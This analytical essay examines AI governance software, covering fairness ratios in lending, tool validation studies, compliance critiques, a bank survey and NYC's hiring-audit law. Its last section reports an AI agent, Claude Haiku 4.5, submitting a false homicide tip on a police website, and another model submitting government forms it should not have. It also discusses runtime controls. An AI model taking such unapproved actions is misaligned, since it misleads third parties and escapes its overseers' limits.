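The model passed the fairness check, but it refuses 30% of the qualified applicants in Group A and 10% of those in Group B, so a qualified applicant from Group A is three times as likely to be refused a loan. If the check had compared approval rates among qualified applicants only, the ratio would have been 0.78 (70% divided by 90%), and the model would have failed at the same threshold.

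The bank's dashboard would show the 0.82 ratio, probably in green, with the owner's name and the date of the last check. It could also show how the ratio has changed. If it had been 0.95 in January, a careful owner would see the decline and might investigate before the ratio reached 0.8. Supporters have this kind of early warning in mind, and a single annual review would probably miss the decline.

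The dashboard would not show the 150 qualified people in Group A whom the model refused, because the bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid. Among the people it approved, 60 of the 410 borrowers in Group A default, or about 15%, compared with 10% in Group B. Someone comparing these rates might conclude that the bank is too lenient with Group A and tighten the rules, which could make the unfairness worse.

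A model can also fail the ratio test without making any mistakes. If 35% of Group A and 50% of Group B were qualified, a model that approved exactly those people would score 0.70 and fail. The bank should still ask why a smaller share of Group A qualifies, but changing the model might not be the answer. When there are few applicants, a couple of decisions can also change the result. If each group had 100 applicants and the model approved 50 from Group B, approving 39 from Group A instead of 41 would lower the ratio from 0.82 to 0.78, and the model would fail instead of passing.

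To find the qualified people it refused, the bank would need information that its monitoring doesn't collect. It could ask experienced loan officers to re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's decision. It could also lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay. Governance software could schedule this work, assign it and store the results, but a person first has to realize that the ratio isn't enough.

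### How much testing the tools have had

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched the literature and narrowed 1,313 papers down to 226 tools for responsible AI. For only 82 of the tools (36.3%) did they find any evidence that the creators had checked whether people could use the tool or whether it had the promised effect.

The review set a low standard for validation, counting hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code. Its examples of validated tools include AI Fairness 360, even though that tool contains the algorithm Kaye criticized. The share of tools with good evidence that they reduce real-world harm must therefore be smaller than 36.3%, perhaps much smaller, but the review doesn't give a figure for it. A lack of validation doesn't prove that a tool fails. Kuehnert and colleagues note that experts built some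 of the untested tools and consulted the people concerned, and may have thought this was enough.

The review also found that researchers' tools concentrate on the technical middle stages of a project. Of the 82 validated tools, 64 address the work of developers, while only 22 address monitoring and 19 deployment. Only eight are for people an AI system affects, such as loan applicants, and many of those tools work only after deployment, when the harm may already have happened.

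These gaps partly favour commercial governance software, which is designed to cover approval, deployment and monitoring. But the review contains little information about how well such software does this, because it excluded tools that were not publicly available. One of the few commercial products it included is IBM Watson Studio, a platform for building models, which the review cites as an example of a real-world pilot.

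In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) looked at ten commercial platforms, including IBM's and Credo AI's. They found that the platforms had largely converged on the same functions, but that vendors typically keep the inner workings of their products confidential. Outside researchers would therefore struggle to repeat the World Privacy Forum's exercise on commercial software.

Yang and colleagues evaluated their own tool, also called PASTA, more openly. A company describes its AI system on a standard form, and a language model compares the description with five laws and policies, including the EU AI Act. This takes under two minutes and costs about $3. The researchers compared the results with experts' judgments using a correlation where 1 means both ranked everything in the same order. The correlation was 0.63 for how seriously a system violated a provision and 0.76 for whether the provision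 was relevant. Twelve AI practitioners also tried the tool and found its reports understandable and useful.

That is decent evidence that the tool can help people without legal training spot compliance problems. But PASTA assesses a description staff have written, so it could correctly approve a form that describes the system inaccurately. The bank in the example above could truthfully report that it checks approval rates for fairness every month, and the form would not show the 150 refusals.

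A large customer, at least, could test directly whether governance software reduces harm. A bank with 40 AI use cases could introduce the software for 20 of them, chosen at random, and add the rest a year later. Independent reviewers who did not know which use cases had the software would then examine a sample of decisions from both groups and count the errors that had hurt customers. The bank's own incident log would be an unreliable measure because monitoring finds problems that nobody noticed before. Good software could therefore increase the number of recorded failures in the first year even as the real number fell.

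## Whether governance software mainly serves compliance and marketing

Critics say companies buy AI governance software to produce the documents that laws require about their AI, even if there is little evidence that the software reduces harm. Each company also decides what to test and what score counts as a pass, and the results go to its own staff. If something later goes wrong, the company can show a regulator or a court a clean record, and the vendor can advertise a satisfied customer.

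*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay on Futurium, makes a harsh version of this argument. Futurium is a European Commission website where members of the public can post, so the essay gives the opinion of its author, whom a commenter addresses as Royce, and not the Commission's. Royce calls the process "liability laundering" and writes, "Everyone has a paper trail. Nobody has ground truth." The essay compares governance software to credit ratings before 2008, when the sellers of risky investments paid for the ratings and regulators relied on them. Royce adds that the monitoring tools often run on the same kind of model as the systems they check, so both may miss the same error.

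Royce offers little evidence. The main example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that filed briefs citing cases an AI system had invented. Royce concludes from this that no human review can catch such errors, but one failure shows only that review is unreliable. Royce's comparison with credit ratings is also loose, because agencies published their ratings for investors, whereas most governance records stay inside the company.

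*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists several concerns about audits of hiring software. One is "audit washing", in which an audit makes a company look responsible without changing much. Others are that auditors may come to serve the companies they audit and may pick whichever data makes bias look smallest.

### How much of the demand comes from regulation

The claim that regulation creates the demand holds up fairly well. Gartner forecasts that spending on AI governance will grow from $492 million in 2026 to more than $1 billion by 2030, about 19% a year, and ties this growth to regulation. It expects AI rules to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and to drive $1 billion in compliance spending. Because the two sums are so close, Gartner seems to regard most of this market as compliance. It also projects that effective tools could cut regulatory expenses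 by 20%, which would benefit the buyer, not borrowers or job applicants.

Gartner published the forecast in February 2026, before the EU postponed some of the most important rules. The high-risk rules in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published the law delaying them on 24 July. The European Commission's timeline now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

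The delay is a useful test of the critics' claim. European sales should weaken until some time in 2027 if companies buy the software only to satisfy regulators, but be affected much less if they buy it to manage risks. SAS still launched AI Navigator in October, but this is weak evidence either way because it had announced the product in April.

Even if regulation explains nearly all the demand for governance software, the software could still be useful, just as smoke alarms installed to meet building codes still warn people of fires.

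### What SAS tells its customers

SAS's executives reject the idea that governance is mainly about compliance. In the April announcement of AI Navigator, Townsend complained that people too often think of it that way and called governance a "growth driver". In SAS's press release about the Chartis ranking, Stu Bradley, its senior vice president for risk, fraud and compliance, called it "a competitive advantage". The argument behind these slogans is reasonable. Employees who know which AI tools their company allows can start using them sooner, and a bank that approves models faster earns from them sooner.

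The product looks more like a compliance tool. On its AI Navigator page, SAS advertises audit readiness and documentation for regulatory reviews. SAS also warned in the April announcement that companies without AI governance face a greater risk of legal penalties. Yet the product page has a disclaimer that information in AI Navigator "does not constitute legal advice or guarantee compliance with any applicable law".

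The disclaimer is correct, because compliance depends on what the customer does, and most vendors' lawyers would probably insist on something similar. But it means that SAS uses the fear of penalties to sell the product while the customer keeps the legal risk. It also counts a little against the critics, since a record that the vendor won't vouch for gives the customer little protection.

SAS's October survey of banks is both evidence and publicity. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), the research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July, with SAS and Microsoft as sponsors. The questions covered the kinds of AI each bank uses, the controls it has, when it expects AI to make credit or risk decisions by itself, and whether the executive would accept a less transparent model that performed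 better. The main results were:

- 76% expect AI to make such decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, and 10% say that it already does
- 18% have fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI
- 19% monitor drift in real time
- 42% lack a "kill switch" for models that cross preset limits
- 63% would use a black-box model, whose decisions they can't explain, if it performed better
- 92% have at least one large language model outside their formal governance framework

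Executives have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own banks, so the results are worth taking seriously, but some findings are less alarming than they sound. The 92% includes any bank with even one language model outside its governance framework, even if the bank has hundreds of models. EconoTimes also reports that, on average, 20% of models were outside the framework, which is more informative. The 18% counts only banks in the top category, so it excludes banks with a working but unfinished process. SAS's German press release nevertheless presents this result as showing that only one bank in five has an "adequate" governance framework.

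The survey has also worked well as publicity. SAS announced it on 22 October in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), and Gibson's article on the South African site IT-Online (2026) has the same headline and opening sentence. Four weeks earlier, SAS had claimed in the title of a German press release that banks lead in AI governance. Both messages can be true if other industries are further behind, but SAS can use either one to sell governance software. SAS Model Manager includes drift monitoring, which 81% of the banks apparently lack in real time.

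Regulatory or compliance concerns were a main or contributing reason for limiting autonomous decisions for 77% of the executives, which supports the defenders of compliance. Many of these executives would accept a model they can't explain, so fear of regulators may restrain their banks more than any wish for transparency does.

### What a record is good for

If a woman believes that a bank's model wrongly refused her a mortgage, the bank may need audit records to say who approved the model or whether anyone had seen a warning. If those records show that the model had failed a test, a court can ask the head of lending why the bank used it. Regulators and auditors can ask the same question before anyone sues. Because managers know this in advance, they have a reason to fix the model.

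The best reply to the critics is that even a bank that cares only about avoiding fines will treat applicants better if a rule protects them and someone enforces it. On this view, compliance gives people outside the bank a say in what its AI does. For this to work, however, the rule has to require something useful and an outsider has to read the records.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows how hard both conditions are to meet. Mayuga (2025) explained to the city council in *Oversight Hearing on the Impact of Automation* that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, using the same kind of ratio as the loan example in the previous section. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. But the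 law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

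These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

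In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers withhold bad audits because they could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which would cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

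This supports the critics' point about who controls the findings, but it complicates their claim that records protect the buyer. Employers seem to have hidden bad audits because those records could hurt them. The existing law lets them publish only the good results. Requiring them to publish every audit would therefore give them a real reason to fix their tools.

Even a published audit can mislead. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits collected up to November 2024 and found that tools could often fail the 0.8 threshold once the analysis allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would drop to 35% and the ratio to 0.70.

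In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of these never reached the responsible department. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their company, DCI, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

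The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The Comptroller found 17 problems in the same documents where the city had found one, which is good evidence for keeping records. The city had even found the 32 companies through publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Without a duty to publish, the researchers and the Comptroller would have had little to examine.

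It is unknown whether the law made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues concluded that the published audits cannot show it either way. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also backed away from them. Dropping the tools helps applicants only if the recruiters who replaced them are less biased, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

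AI governance software would have made it easier to comply with this law, though probably not to do more than it required. An employer could list its hiring tools, record how much weight recruiters gave each score, store the audits and get a reminder after a year. DLA Piper, which advises employers, recommends keeping an inventory and organized records for this purpose. It also suggests that employers consider having their audits reviewed under legal privilege, which generally keeps lawyers' advice confidential. Such a review could lead an employer to fix a biased tool, but applicants might never learn of the problem. The software would do more good under a law that set a minimum ratio, required employers to register all their hiring tools, and gave the city the power and staff to inspect the records.

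### A false tip to the police

Hiring tools score people, but AI agents can also act, which creates risks that an annual audit would probably miss. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026), and disclosed the incident in a report two days later.

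An AI inventory would not have stopped the tip. It could have listed the project, its owner and the model, but not the police website, which the model reached at random. It might have shortened the 81 days between the tip and the notification if the owner had also been required to review what the model did.

A policy check before the project began could have prevented the incident. A reviewer who asked whether the model could submit forms on live websites might have required saved copies of the pages, or at least excluded police and emergency services. But the reviewer would have had to think of this, and the model would have had to obey any limit that existed only as an instruction. Anderson describes another incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

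Runtime enforcement was the most dependable option. Software between the model and the web could have blocked every form, or held each one until a person approved it. A filter for abusive language or personal data might well have passed a polite message offering information about a murder, but a simple rule against submitting forms to unapproved websites would have stopped the message whatever it contained. Such a rule needs no language model, so it also avoids the problem in Royce's Futurium essay of a monitor that shares the weaknesses of the model it checks. However, Claude could then have tried fewer of the tasks Anthropic wanted to see.

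Anthropic developed the model and ran the project, so it could both restrict the model and retrain it. A bank that rents the same model can only restrict it. The bank decides which data the model can access, which actions it may take, who must approve them and when to switch it off. Governance software can help with all of these controls, which address a large share of what could go wrong for the bank's customers.

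The bank can't change how the developer trained the model, including whatever could lead it to send a false tip. It also can't control who else uses the model or how well the developer protects it from theft. EU law partly reflects this division by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and mitigate those risks, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. The bank can record in its inventory that the developer has published safety tests, and run some tests of its own. If the model can help a criminal plan a cyberattack, the bank can prevent its own chatbot from doing so, but the criminal can rent the model directly from the developer.
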